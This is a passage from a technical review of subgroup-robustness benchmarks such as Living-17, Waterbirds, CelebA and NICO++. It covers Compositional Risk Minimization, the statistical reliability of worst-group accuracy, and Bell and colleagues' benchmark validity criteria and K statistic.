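Santurkar and colleagues also tried four training methods that make networks less sensitive to changes in an image. Erase noise hides a random block of the picture, and Gaussian noise adds random speckle. Adversarial training adds tiny changes chosen to cause errors. Stylized training repaints the images so that texture is no longer a useful cue. On Living-17, a ResNet-18 scored 58.2% on new subtypes with standard training, 59.6% with erase noise, 55.8% with mild adversarial training, 46.2% with Gaussian noise and 44.0% with stylized training.

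The gain from erase noise is within the margin of error. Stylized training did poorly, which suggests that texture, such as fur or scales, helps in recognizing a new subtype. The researchers did not tune these methods thoroughly and expected weaker Gaussian noise to do better.

The size of the drop also depends on which subtypes are in the test set. When the test subtypes were close relatives of the training subtypes in the hierarchy, accuracy on them was much higher than when they were distant relatives. Accuracy on familiar subtypes barely changed. A BREEDS score therefore describes one particular split, and a real classifier may encounter subtypes that are closer to its training data or further from it.

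### Living-17 and ImageNetBG in SubpopBench

In 2023, Yang and colleagues included Living-17 (as "Living17") in SubpopBench. ERM scored 27.7%, and the best of the 17 methods, ReWeightCRT, scored 33.1%. ReWeightCRT refits the last layer with more weight on rarer classes. The summary table lists these scores among worst-group accuracies, but in the detailed results they are averages over the whole test set. Accuracy on the worst class was 5.7% for ERM and 9.3% for ReWeightCRT, while random guessing among the 17 classes would give 5.9%.

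ReWeightCRT's 5.4-point lead is weak evidence for the method. Living17's classes are all the same size, so weighting them by size does nothing. ReSample, which draws the classes equally often, should also change almost nothing, yet it scored 31.4%, 3.7 points above ERM. Hyperparameter choices and chance can therefore produce differences of a few points on this dataset. Yang and colleagues also found no gain from balancing in their two-stage experiments on datasets with missing groups.

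ERM's 27.7% is also less than half the 58.2% that a ResNet-50 reached on Living-17 in 2020. Shorter training probably explains much of this gap. Yang and colleagues trained their network from scratch for only 30,000 steps, about 50 to 100 passes through the data, while the BREEDS experiments used 450 passes. They also searched learning rates only up to 0.01, whereas the BREEDS networks started at 0.1. Those settings suit pretrained networks, which the benchmark uses for its other image datasets.

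Training from scratch was still reasonable because the held-out subtypes are ImageNet classes. This overlap also makes it hard to test modern backbones fairly on BREEDS, since most were trained on ImageNet or on larger collections that probably include the same animals.

ImageNetBG, the other SubpopBench dataset without group labels, tests how well networks classify objects on backgrounds that were absent from training. Networks train on ordinary photographs of nine broad classes and then classify the same kinds of object on swapped backgrounds. Nobody has labelled the backgrounds, so researchers can't calculate accuracy for each pair of class and background. ERM scored 76.8%, and the best method, CRT, scored 78.2%. The backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, the source of ImageNetBG, so it had already been trained on these kinds of object.

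### Inferring a missing combination

When only the combination is new, a method can try to work out what it should look like from the combinations it has. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, proposed a way to do this, which they call CRM. It assumes that the probability of an image x, given its class y and attribute a, has the form

P(x | y, a) = exp(−E₁(x, y) − E₂(x, a)) / Z(y, a).

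The energy E₁(x, y) is low when the image fits the class and high when it doesn't. E₂(x, a) does the same for the attribute, and Z(y, a) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The important assumption is that the two energies add, which means that how well an image fits "waterbird" does not depend on whether it is supposed to show land or water.

If this holds, three groups of Waterbirds determine the fourth. Writing E for the total energy of a group,

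E(waterbird, land) = E(landbird, land) − E(landbird, water) + E(waterbird, water).

The landbird terms on the right cancel, and so do the water terms, leaving the energy of a waterbird plus the energy of a land background.

An example from Mahajan and colleagues, restated here in terms of Waterbirds, shows how this changes a prediction. Each image consists of two numbers, one describing the bird and one describing the background. The bird number is centred on 1 for landbirds and −1 for waterbirds, and the background number is centred on 1 for water and −1 for land. Both have a variance of one around their centres. The energy is then half the squared distance from the image to the group's centre, plus a constant that is the same for every group.

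The training set has equal numbers of images from three groups and no waterbirds on land. The table shows the calculation for a test image at (−1, −1), the most typical waterbird on land.

| | Centre | Energy | Probability, three groups | Probability, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | (1, −1) | 2 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| Landbirds on water | (1, 1) | 4 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | (−1, 1) | 2 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
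| Waterbirds on land | (−1, −1) | 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 | – | 77.6% |

A classifier that allows only for the three training groups gives "landbird" a probability of 53% and gets this image wrong. Including the fourth group raises the probability of "waterbird" to 88%. Over all waterbirds on land, the ideal three-group classifier would be right about 46% of the time and the ideal four-group classifier 84%.

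### How CRM trains a classifier

CRM does not have to model whole images, which would be very hard. It trains a classifier in two steps:

1. Train a network to predict the group, meaning the class and the attribute together, from the groups that exist in training. Its output for each group is minus the two energies, plus the logarithm of the group's share of the training data, minus a learned offset B for that group.
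2. Keep the energies, but replace the training shares with the shares expected at test time. By default these are equal for all groups, including the missing one. Then replace the learned offsets with recalculated ones.

To classify a new image, the method adds up the probabilities of all the groups in each class.

The offset stands in for the logarithm of Z, which can differ between groups. The network can't learn it for a group with no examples, so Mahajan and colleagues calculate it from the training images as

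B*(y, a) = log of the average over x of [ exp(−E(x, y, a)) / Σ P(y′, a′) exp(−E(x, y′, a′) − B(y′, a′)) ],

where the sum runs over the groups in the training set. The denominator estimates how common images like x are in training. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that the training images are an uneven sample of all possible images.

In the example above, Z is the same for every group and the offsets make no difference. But on the six real datasets in the experiments, keeping the learned offsets lowered worst-group accuracy by 9 to 28 points.

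Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the best possible predictions for a missing group if the energies add, the network learns the training groups perfectly, and the test proportions are known. They also prove that the training groups must be enough to work out the missing one. If Waterbirds had only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, no combination of their energies would give the energy of a waterbird on land, because the bird and the background would always change together.

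With more attributes, the share of combinations that a training set needs can become very small. For m attributes with d values each, the proof requires about

2c(md + d log d)

randomly drawn combinations to cover all d^m of them with a probability above 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with ten values each and a 90% probability, that is about 1,460 draws for 100,000 combinations. The result holds only when d is large enough, so this figure is an illustration of the growth rate rather than a guarantee.

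### Dropping groups from real benchmarks

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by deleting one group from the training and validation sets and leaving the test set unchanged. They repeated this for each group and averaged the results. NICO++ already lacks some groups in training, so they only removed those groups from its validation set.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last two columns show scores on the standard datasets. LC and sLA are earlier methods that adjust a classifier's outputs for how common the groups are, which serves much the same purpose as balancing.

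| | ERM | Group DRO | LC | sLA | CRM | Group DRO, standard | CRM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 78.7% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 80.7% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
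| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% |

Removing a group from the training data lowered group DRO's score by 45 points on Waterbirds and 23 on CelebA, while CRM's fell by about 7 points on each. Group DRO did no better than ERM on Waterbirds, as expected from the argument about weights. CRM led the best other method by 14 points on CelebA but by only 2 to 5 points elsewhere, and its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the standard error of CRM's score.

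Some cases are harder than the averages suggest. In the worst case on MultiNLI, CRM scored 31.0% and sLA 19.7%. The cases also differ in how much training data remains. Dropping landbirds on land from Waterbirds removes 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and leaves only 184 landbirds, so low scores there can reflect a lack of data as well as the missing combination.

Some of the baselines look weak. Group DRO scored 57.0% on the standard version of MultiNLI, while Sagawa and colleagues reported 77.7% and Yang and colleagues 76.0%, so Group DRO's score with a missing group may also be too low. The comparison includes neither SUBG nor RWG, so it doesn't show how well plain group balancing performs when a group is missing.

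Waterbirds is also a favourable test of the central assumption, because its birds and backgrounds come from separate photographs, so their contributions should nearly add. In a real photograph, a duck's appearance depends on the background because its legs are visible on land but usually hidden on water. CRM still outperforms the other methods on MetaShift, which uses real photographs, so the assumption does not have to hold exactly.

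CRM needs attribute labels for every training image, which Mahajan and colleagues describe as its main limitation. Its advantage may be larger when several attributes are labelled. On a version of CelebA with three more labelled attributes, its lead over the next best method grew from 14.0 to 28.9 points.

### When pretraining covers the gap

Pretraining may expose a model to a combination that is missing from its training set. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on NICO++ using ERM without group labels. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after pretraining on ImageNet-1k and 50.0% after pretraining on either ImageNet-21k or SWAG, a collection of social-media photographs. None of the 17 methods tested with the standard ResNet-50 produced as large an improvement, and their scores ranged from 25.0% to 38.0%. The gain did not extend to every network, as a ResNet scored 40.0% with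 both ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k.

Pretraining probably also explains why CLIP beat ERM on most of the Spawrious tasks, where the test combinations of breed and background never occur in training.

Images from the web are less likely to fill the gaps in medical archives. ISIC, for example, has almost no photographs of skin cancers beside a coloured patch.

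## How reliable is worst-group accuracy as a statistic?

Worst-group accuracy is often measured on a few hundred test images or fewer, so it can vary by several points by chance. Taking the lowest of several group scores also makes the result too low on average. Researchers tune their methods on even fewer images than they test on.

### Sampling error

If a classifier has probability p of being right on an image from some group, its measured accuracy on n independent test images has a standard error of

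√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 points for the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, 1.2 points for each of the two waterbird groups in Waterbirds, which have 642 test images each, and 0.2 points for the whole CelebA test set. A measured score of 90% on blond men is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 86% to 94%.

Two classifiers tested on the same photographs share some of this error, because both tend to fail on the hard ones. Only the photographs that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference between their scores. If these make up a share d of the group, the difference has a standard error of about √(d / n). The table assumes that d = 10% and that the worst group is a waterbird group on Waterbirds and blond men on CelebA. It compares the resulting standard errors with some leads from recent papers.

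| | Lead (points) | Lead in test images | Standard error of the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSFM over DFR, Waterbirds | 0.8 | 5 of 642 | 1.2 |
| SAGE over DISC, Waterbirds | 0.8 | 5 of 642 | 1.2 |
| HSFM over DFR, CelebA | 0.9 | 2 of 180 | 2.4 |
| SAGE over MaskTune, CelebA | 7.7 | 14 of 180 | 2.4 |

The first three leads are smaller than their standard errors. Only SAGE's lead on CelebA is clearly larger than chance would produce. It would be more than twice its standard error even if the two methods disagreed on 20% of the photographs.

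The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test set can reliably detect. A 5% significance test will detect a true difference in 80% of repeated experiments if that difference is about 2.8 standard errors. With d = 10%, that is 6.6 points on 180 images and 3.5 points on 642. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 7,800 photographs of blond men, but CelebA has only 1,749 across all its splits.

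*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) applies this idea to audits that compare a model's results between groups of people. The thesis uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculates the smallest disparity an auditor can detect at each group size. If a disparity is smaller than that, the auditor can't tell from the data whether the model treats the group differently.

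### Why the spread over seeds is too small

Most papers report how much a score varies over three to five training runs with different random seeds. For DFR, Yang and colleagues report 73.7% ± 0.8 on CelebA and 89.0% ± 0.2 on Waterbirds. The sampling errors at those accuracies are larger, at 3.3 points for the 180 images in CelebA's worst group and 1.2 points for the 642 images in Waterbirds' worst group.

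The seed changes how the network trains, but the test photographs stay the same. A photograph that the network misclassifies under every seed lowers every score equally, so it adds nothing to the spread across seeds.

Suppose a network gets 85% of the blond men right in every run, 5% wrong in every run, and the other 10% right half the time. Its average accuracy on this group is 90%. Its score would vary by about 1.2 points between runs, but the choice of photographs for the test set would add an error of about 1.9 points, which averaging over more seeds would not reduce.

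The spread is also only a rough estimate of the variation it covers. With three runs and normally distributed scores, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between half and six times the measured one.

Seed variation is the right error to report for a claim that one method would beat another again on the same 180 photographs. A claim about blond men in general also has to include the sampling error from those photographs.

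### The lowest of several noisy scores

Suppose a classifier is right on exactly 90% of images in each of four groups, and each group has 180 test images. By chance, some groups will score above 90% and others below, and worst-group accuracy reports the lowest. On average, the lowest of four independent, normally distributed values is 1.03 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is

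90 − 1.03 × 2.24 = 87.7%.

Measured worst-group accuracy is always biased downward. It is the lowest of the measured group accuracies, so it can't exceed the measured accuracy of the group that is truly worst. Its expected value therefore can't exceed the true worst-group accuracy.

The bias depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. If a network trained with ERM classifies 45% of blond men correctly and over 90% of everyone else, blond men will have the lowest score in practically every test set, and the bias is close to zero. The bias is larger for a method that has made the groups' accuracies nearly equal. If only the two waterbird groups in Waterbirds are tied for lowest at 90%, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 0.7 points too low. Worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates how much robust methods gain over ERM.

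Measures of inequality between groups have the opposite bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the gap between the best and worst groups, and several related measures, are too large on average because sampling noise pushes the groups' scores apart. A model that works equally well for every group can therefore appear unequal, especially when some groups are small.

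### Hundreds of groups

The bias grows with the number of groups. In Stylized Meta-Album, the collection of repainted photographs, a task with K classes and K styles has K² groups. Mussard and colleagues treat the accuracies of these groups as independent draws with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, and give the expected minimum as

μ − σ√(2 log K²).

This is an approximation for normally distributed values and many groups, and it overstates the drop. The table compares it with the exact values for the normal distribution.

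| Groups | 4 | 16 | 64 | 144 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop below the mean, formula | 1.7σ | 2.4σ | 2.9σ | 3.2σ | 3.5σ |
| Drop below the mean, exact | 1.0σ | 1.8σ | 2.3σ | 2.6σ | 3.0σ |

If every group had 180 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the expected worst-group accuracy would fall from 87.7% with four groups to about 83% with 400.

Part of this drop is real, because σ can come from differences in difficulty between groups as well as from sampling noise. If it comes from sampling noise, no group is as bad as the score suggests, and a larger test set would raise the score. If the groups really differ in difficulty, adding groups makes it more likely that one is very hard, and the low score is correct. Mussard and colleagues expect both effects in their data, but their formula doesn't separate them.

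NICO++ is the extreme case in SubpopBench, with 360 possible groups and 17,483 test images, or about 49 per group. Even if a classifier had a true accuracy of 80% on every group and each group had 50 test images, its expected worst-group accuracy would be only about 62%.

The published scores suggest that some groups are far smaller than 50 images. Yang and colleagues report 33.3% ± 0.0 for CRT and ReWeightCRT, and 25.0% ± 0.0 for ReWeight, which weights each image by the inverse of its class's size. Neither figure is possible in a group of 50, where accuracy can only be a multiple of 2%. A group of 12 could produce both, with four images right for 33.3% and three for 25.0%. The scores could also come from two different groups, one of three images and one of four, with one image right in each.

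Other scores fit this explanation. JTT's 30.6% is the average of 25.0%, 33.3% and 33.3%, and ERM's 35.0% is the average of 25.0%, 40.0% and 40.0%. The reported spreads match these combinations too.

The way Yang and colleagues split the data would also produce small groups. They aimed for 25 validation and 50 test images from every pair of class and context, which would give 18,000 test images. The actual test set is 517 short, so some pairs didn't have enough photographs. They give only the total, so the exact group sizes have to be guessed, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for two different methods to classify exactly 16 images correctly in a group of 48 under all three seeds.

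Differences between methods on NICO++ therefore probably depend on a handful of photographs. Likewise, a vision transformer's improvement from 33.3% to 50.0% with more pretraining data could mean one more correctly classified image in a group of six, or two more in a group of 12.

### Noise in model selection

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The smallest validation groups have 133 images in Waterbirds and 182 in CelebA, so at 90% accuracy on these groups, the standard errors are 2.6 and 2.2 points.

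Suppose one setting has a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land, another has 88%, and their predictions differ on 10% of these images. A researcher who compares them on 133 images and breaks ties at random will choose the worse setting nearly a quarter of the time.

Trying more settings adds to the problem, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate that setting's true accuracy. If 16 settings each had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors, the best would score about 94% on a group of 133 images. Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is smaller. The search is still useful for removing clearly bad settings, but the choice among the good ones is partly luck.

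The published spread also leaves out chance variation in the hyperparameter search. Yang and colleagues repeated only the setting each search selected, and another search might have chosen a different one. Repeating the whole search several times would show how much this matters, but it would multiply the computation required.

With many groups, worst-group accuracy on the validation set can become almost useless for choosing settings. The texture set in Stylized Meta-Album has about 120 photographs per class, which leaves at most 24 validation images per group. Mussard and colleagues searched for settings with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. When worst-group accuracy is close to zero for nearly every setting, those scores give the search almost no guidance.

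Their alternative is top-M worst-group accuracy, the average accuracy of the M lowest-scoring groups. They used it only to choose settings, and judged the final models by ordinary worst-group accuracy so that the results could be compared with earlier work. The table shows SUBG's test results, averaged here over six image sets, for each of the three validation measures they used to choose its settings. For each image set and each K, they drew ten selections of classes and styles and trained five times on each.

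| | Chosen by overall accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 (4 groups) | 62.3% | 63.9% | 64.1% |
| K = 4 (16 groups) | 65.9% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| K = 8 (64 groups) | 43.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |

With eight groups (K = 8), top-3 accuracy, the average over the three worst groups, did better than worst-group accuracy on five of the six sets, by 4.0 points on average. Most of that gain came from two sets, birds (94.2% against 84.2%) and plants (66.9% against 59.5%). With four groups, it did better on only three sets. Using top-3 accuracy makes almost no difference in that case, because the average of the three worst groups is close to the average of all four.

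At K = 8, even overall accuracy was slightly better than worst-group accuracy for choosing settings. The validation sets are balanced, so a network can't raise its overall accuracy by ignoring rare groups, as it can on skewed data.

Top-3 accuracy is less noisy than the minimum because it averages over more images. It is still biased downward because it selects groups that scored low partly by chance. It also requires choosing M, the number of groups to average, and with a large M a classifier could fail completely on one group without much effect on the score.

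### Why precision falls as worst-group accuracy rises

In SubpopBench, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher adjusted accuracy but lower precision on their worst class. A formula for precision helps to explain why. Let π be the share of a class in the test data, r the share of its members that the classifier recognizes, and f the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the class. Then

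precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

The worst group often belongs to the rarer class. The easiest way to raise its accuracy is to make the network predict that class more often, which raises both r and f. Precision falls if f grows by a larger factor than r. This usually happens, because the network's most confident predictions of that class are mostly correct, and less confident ones include more errors per correct prediction.

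On CheXpert chest X-rays, for example, group DRO recognized 1.7 times as large a share of healthy patients as ERM did, but it also wrongly cleared 3 times as large a share of ill patients. Precision on the healthy class therefore fell from about 44% to 30%.

This trade-off, which Yang and colleagues call fundamental, applies mainly to changes in how readily a network gives one answer. A network that has learned to distinguish the classes better can both raise r and lower f. Yang and colleagues also list expected calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy, as falling when worst-group accuracy rises. Lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would not by itself be a trade-off.

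Precision has a drawback of its own as a measure, since it changes with π even if the classifier doesn't. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a set of statistical tools for medical imaging, warn against comparing it between groups in which the disease is not equally common. They include a corrected version, precision gain, defined as

(precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision).

Substituting the formula for precision reduces precision gain to 1 − f/r, which does not depend on π. On CheXpert, precision gain falls from about 0.86 for ERM to 0.74 for group DRO, so the rarity of healthy patients in the data does not fully explain the loss of precision.

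### Intervals, corrections and pooling

The simplest remedy is to report an interval for the worst group. The usual "plus or minus two standard errors" works badly for small groups and extreme scores. If a classifier gets four out of four images right, it gives 100% ± 0. Sutariya and Petersen use the Wilson interval instead, which for a measured accuracy p̂ is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

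with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Four right out of four gives 51% to 100%, and one out of four gives 5% to 70%. For 162 of 180 blond men, the interval is 84.7% to 93.6%.

A Wilson interval describes one group chosen in advance, so it doesn't correct for picking the lowest score. Lum and colleagues show that bootstrap intervals for this kind of summary often miss the true value too. Bootstrapping draws new test sets from the existing one, with replacement, and recalculates the minimum each time, which adds a second round of noise. In the example of four groups that are all truly 90% accurate, the measured minimum averages 87.7%, and the minimum in the resampled test sets averages about 86.7%.

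They propose measuring the variance of accuracy between groups, because its bias has a simple form. With K groups, the variance of the measured accuracies is on average

true variance + (1/K) Σ_k σ_k²,

where σ_k is the standard error of group k. Subtracting an estimate of the second term removes the bias, and a second correction accounts for the noise that bootstrapping adds. On a dataset for predicting income, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, and the corrected one did not. This estimator measures how unequal the groups are, however, and doesn't say how accurate the classifier is on the worst one.

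If a benchmark has a labelled validation set, researchers can remove the downward bias more simply by identifying the worst group on that set and reporting the group's accuracy on the test set. The noise that affected the choice of group doesn't carry over to the test images. The result may be slightly too high if the chosen group isn't the worst one.

Testing for differences between many groups also produces false alarms. Sutariya and Petersen let users exclude very small groups and apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They compare each group with people who differ from it in every attribute, such as women under 25 with men of 25 or over. The same rule would compare waterbirds on land with landbirds on water. The background is misleading for both groups, so the test could miss a model's reliance on it.

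Excluding small groups often leaves out the groups of most concern. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. A quarter of the test set's 32 groups have fewer than ten patients.

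Their method fits one regression across all the groups, predicting each group's accuracy from features such as age band, sex and combinations of the two. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 then also draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80. A penalty on the regression's weights controls how much each estimate depends on other groups' results. This adds some bias but greatly reduces noise, and in their experiments the method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups.

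Pooling could help with NICO++, where the estimate for a group with a handful of photographs could use results for the same class in other contexts and for other classes in the same context. Pooling is riskier on Waterbirds, where the failure occurs only in particular combinations of bird and background. The ERM network correctly classified 60% of waterbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water and 99.6% of landbirds on land. A regression with one effect for the bird and one for the background would estimate 74% for waterbirds on land, 14 points too high. Adding a term for the combination lets the regression fit the true figure, but the penalty shrinks that term when the group is small, which hides part of the failure that Waterbirds is meant to expose.

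## Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

Two benchmarks that measure how well a training method handles shortcuts should rank methods in roughly the same order. In 2024, Bell and colleagues compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for the datasets in SubpopBench, and found that the rankings often differ. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which refits the last layer on balanced validation images, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

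### How strong is the disagreement?

Bell and colleagues measured agreement with Pearson's r, which ranges from 1 (a perfect increasing linear relationship) through 0 (no linear relationship) to −1 (a perfect decreasing one). They argue that the disagreement doesn't come from one benchmark having become too easy, since the methods' scores vary about as much on Waterbirds (standard deviation 6.2 points) as on NICO++ (5.8 points).

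The negative correlation is weak, however. Across the 19 methods in the tables Bell and colleagues used, r is about −0.15, and with so few methods a value between −0.46 and 0.46 is not statistically significant. The correlation also depends on whether DFR is included. The table shows r with and without DFR, for the published scores with group labels and for those without. Bell and colleagues used the scores with group labels, for which Yang and colleagues had chosen each method's settings on the test set.

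| | DFR on Waterbirds | DFR on NICO++ | r, all methods | r, without DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With group labels | 91.0% (1st of 19) | 23.7% (18th of 19) | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Without group labels | 89.0% (1st of 17) | 38.0% (1st of 17) | 0.39 | −0.12 |

Without group labels, DFR ranks first on both Waterbirds and NICO++, so the most striking disagreement between them disappears. Its lead on NICO++ is small, at 38.0% against 35.0% for ERM, and each score has a spread of about four points. With or without group labels, a method's score on Waterbirds is a poor predictor of its score on NICO++.

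DFR's poor result with group labels may be due more to a shortage of data than to shortcuts. Its average accuracy on NICO++ was also low, at 75.6% against 84.5% for ERM. Balancing up to 360 groups, with at most 25 validation images in each, could leave too few images to fit a last layer for 60 classes, while balancing only the classes would keep more of them. Only ReWeightCRT scored lower than DFR with group labels, at 23.3%, while CRT had the highest score, 43.3%. A 20-point gap between two such similar methods suggests that chance has a large effect on results in the smallest NICO++ groups.

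The mild correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular benchmarks, also depends heavily on one method. It is about 0.38 across all 19 methods, but without MMD, a feature-matching method, it rises to 0.70, which is fairly good agreement. MMD scored 83.9% on Waterbirds but only 24.4% on CelebA, where ERM scored 62.6%.

Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement in WILDS, but Yang and colleagues count only four methods in that comparison, too few for a correlation to mean much.

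### What a useful benchmark should do

Researchers often handle contradictory results by averaging over all the benchmarks. Bell and colleagues object that the benchmarks may measure different things, some of them irrelevant to spurious correlations, and propose three requirements a benchmark must meet to be included.

Their *ERM failure* requirement is that ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others, which they measure by the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy across groups. If all the groups have similar accuracy, a specialized method has no real worst group to improve.

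*Discriminative power* requires that different methods get different scores, measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. In the paper's data, benchmarks with a larger ERM failure also separated the methods more clearly, and every benchmark met both requirements or neither.

*Convergent validity* means that a benchmark should agree with others that test the same thing, and agree less with those that test something else. Checking it requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are, and a statistic called K was devised for this purpose.

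### The statistic K

K compares two networks of the same design. One is trained with ERM, and the other with group reweighting, which penalizes reliance on the shortcut. If X and Y are the images and correct labels of the worst test group, then

K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, ERM network) ].

A high K means that the reweighted network gives the correct labels a much higher probability than the ERM network does, so the spurious correlation was a large part of what made the task hard.

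CelebA has the highest value, 2.39, which with natural logarithms is a ratio of about 11. For example, if the ERM network gave a typical blond man an 8% probability of being blond, the reweighted network would give him about 87%. NICO++ has the lowest value, −0.47, a ratio of about 0.63, so reweighting made the predictions for its worst group less accurate. A correct answer that had a probability of 40% under ERM would fall to about 25%.

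This reading treats K as an average per image. The formula could also mean the joint probability of all the labels in the group, but then a ratio of 11 spread over 180 blond men would be a tiny change for each. That would not fit the large gains from reweighting on CelebA.

Mutual information, the usual alternative to K, measures only how often the attribute and the class occur together. Bell and colleagues want K to also reflect how easily a network can learn each one. Replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds with pure noise lowers K but leaves mutual information unchanged.

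Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with photographs of urban scenes (streets and city centres) and rural ones (farms and cultivated fields), keeping every group the same size. Citybirds had the same K as Waterbirds. Replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with solid grey lowered K about as much as replacing them with noise.

They also built Animals vs. Plants, a dataset where the attribute should be useless. The attribute is the continent an image comes from, Asia or Europe, and the group proportions match those of Waterbirds. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's features couldn't guess the continent better than chance. The dataset's K was 0.22.

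K was stable in other respects too. Values calculated with group DRO instead of reweighting correlated at 0.97 with the originals, and values from networks trained with other learning rates or batch sizes correlated above 0.9. Randomly flipping the attribute labels made K less able to detect the spurious correlation, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the group labels.

A low K is harder to interpret than a high one, because it can mean either that there is no useful shortcut or that reweighting failed to remove it. MultiNLI has a K of −0.15, yet in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy by nine points, while group reweighting raised it by two. On NICO++, reweighting also can't help the test groups that have no training images.

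### Which benchmarks pass?

Convergent validity combines K with the correlations between benchmarks. For each benchmark, Bell and colleagues plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in K, and fitted a straight line. Their score is how steeply the line falls. Waterbirds scores 0.41, so its fitted correlation with another benchmark drops by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K. CelebA's K is about one unit from that of Waterbirds. On the fitted line, a benchmark with CelebA's K would therefore have a correlation with Waterbirds about 0.44 lower than a benchmark with the same K as Waterbirds.

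The table shows results for ten benchmarks, from the team's own runs of 22 methods with group labels. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with misleading colours.

| | K | ERM failure (points) | Discriminative power (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
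| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

CelebA, CheXpert, Waterbirds and Citybirds do well on all three requirements: ERM failure, discriminative power and convergent validity. Bell and colleagues still reject CelebA because of its gender label. ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, and MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity.

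The borderline cases depend on judgment because no cutoffs are stated. For example, MetaShift passes on discriminative power with 3.0 points, while ImageNetBG fails with 2.2.

The verdict on MultiNLI is doubtful for a more serious reason. MultiNLI is a text dataset, and the team calculated its K with BERT but used a ResNet-50 for the image datasets. They say that K values from different models can't be compared, and they later leave CivilComments, the other text dataset, out of a test for that reason. But MultiNLI's score seems to come from comparing it with all the other benchmarks, most of which are image datasets, so it doesn't show much about whether MultiNLI is a valid test. The same goes for CivilComments' good score.

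Waterbirds has an unusual advantage because Citybirds uses the same birds in the same proportions. The two will agree closely, and their values of K are equal, so including both pulls the fitted line in the right direction for each. Waterbirds might still have scored well without Citybirds, but the published score doesn't show whether it would have.

ImageNetBG fails the ERM-failure test partly because it has no background labels. The test uses the nine classes as groups instead, and ERM does about equally well on each. ERM could still do badly on particular backgrounds within a class. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on well-defined attributes.

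### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

The practical advice is therefore to calculate K for one's own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best there. Bell and colleagues tested this by treating each dataset in turn as the new problem. They added Dollar Street, a set of household photographs with 42 object classes and geographic regions as the groups.

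They compared the advice with two simpler rules, which pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over only the valid ones. Those rules picked group DRO and ReSample, which draws from each group equally often when group labels are available. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the method each rule picked.

| | Best on all benchmarks (group DRO) | Best on valid benchmarks (ReSample) | Best on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark and its best method |
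|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% | CheXpert, CBLoss |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% | Citybirds, group reweighting |
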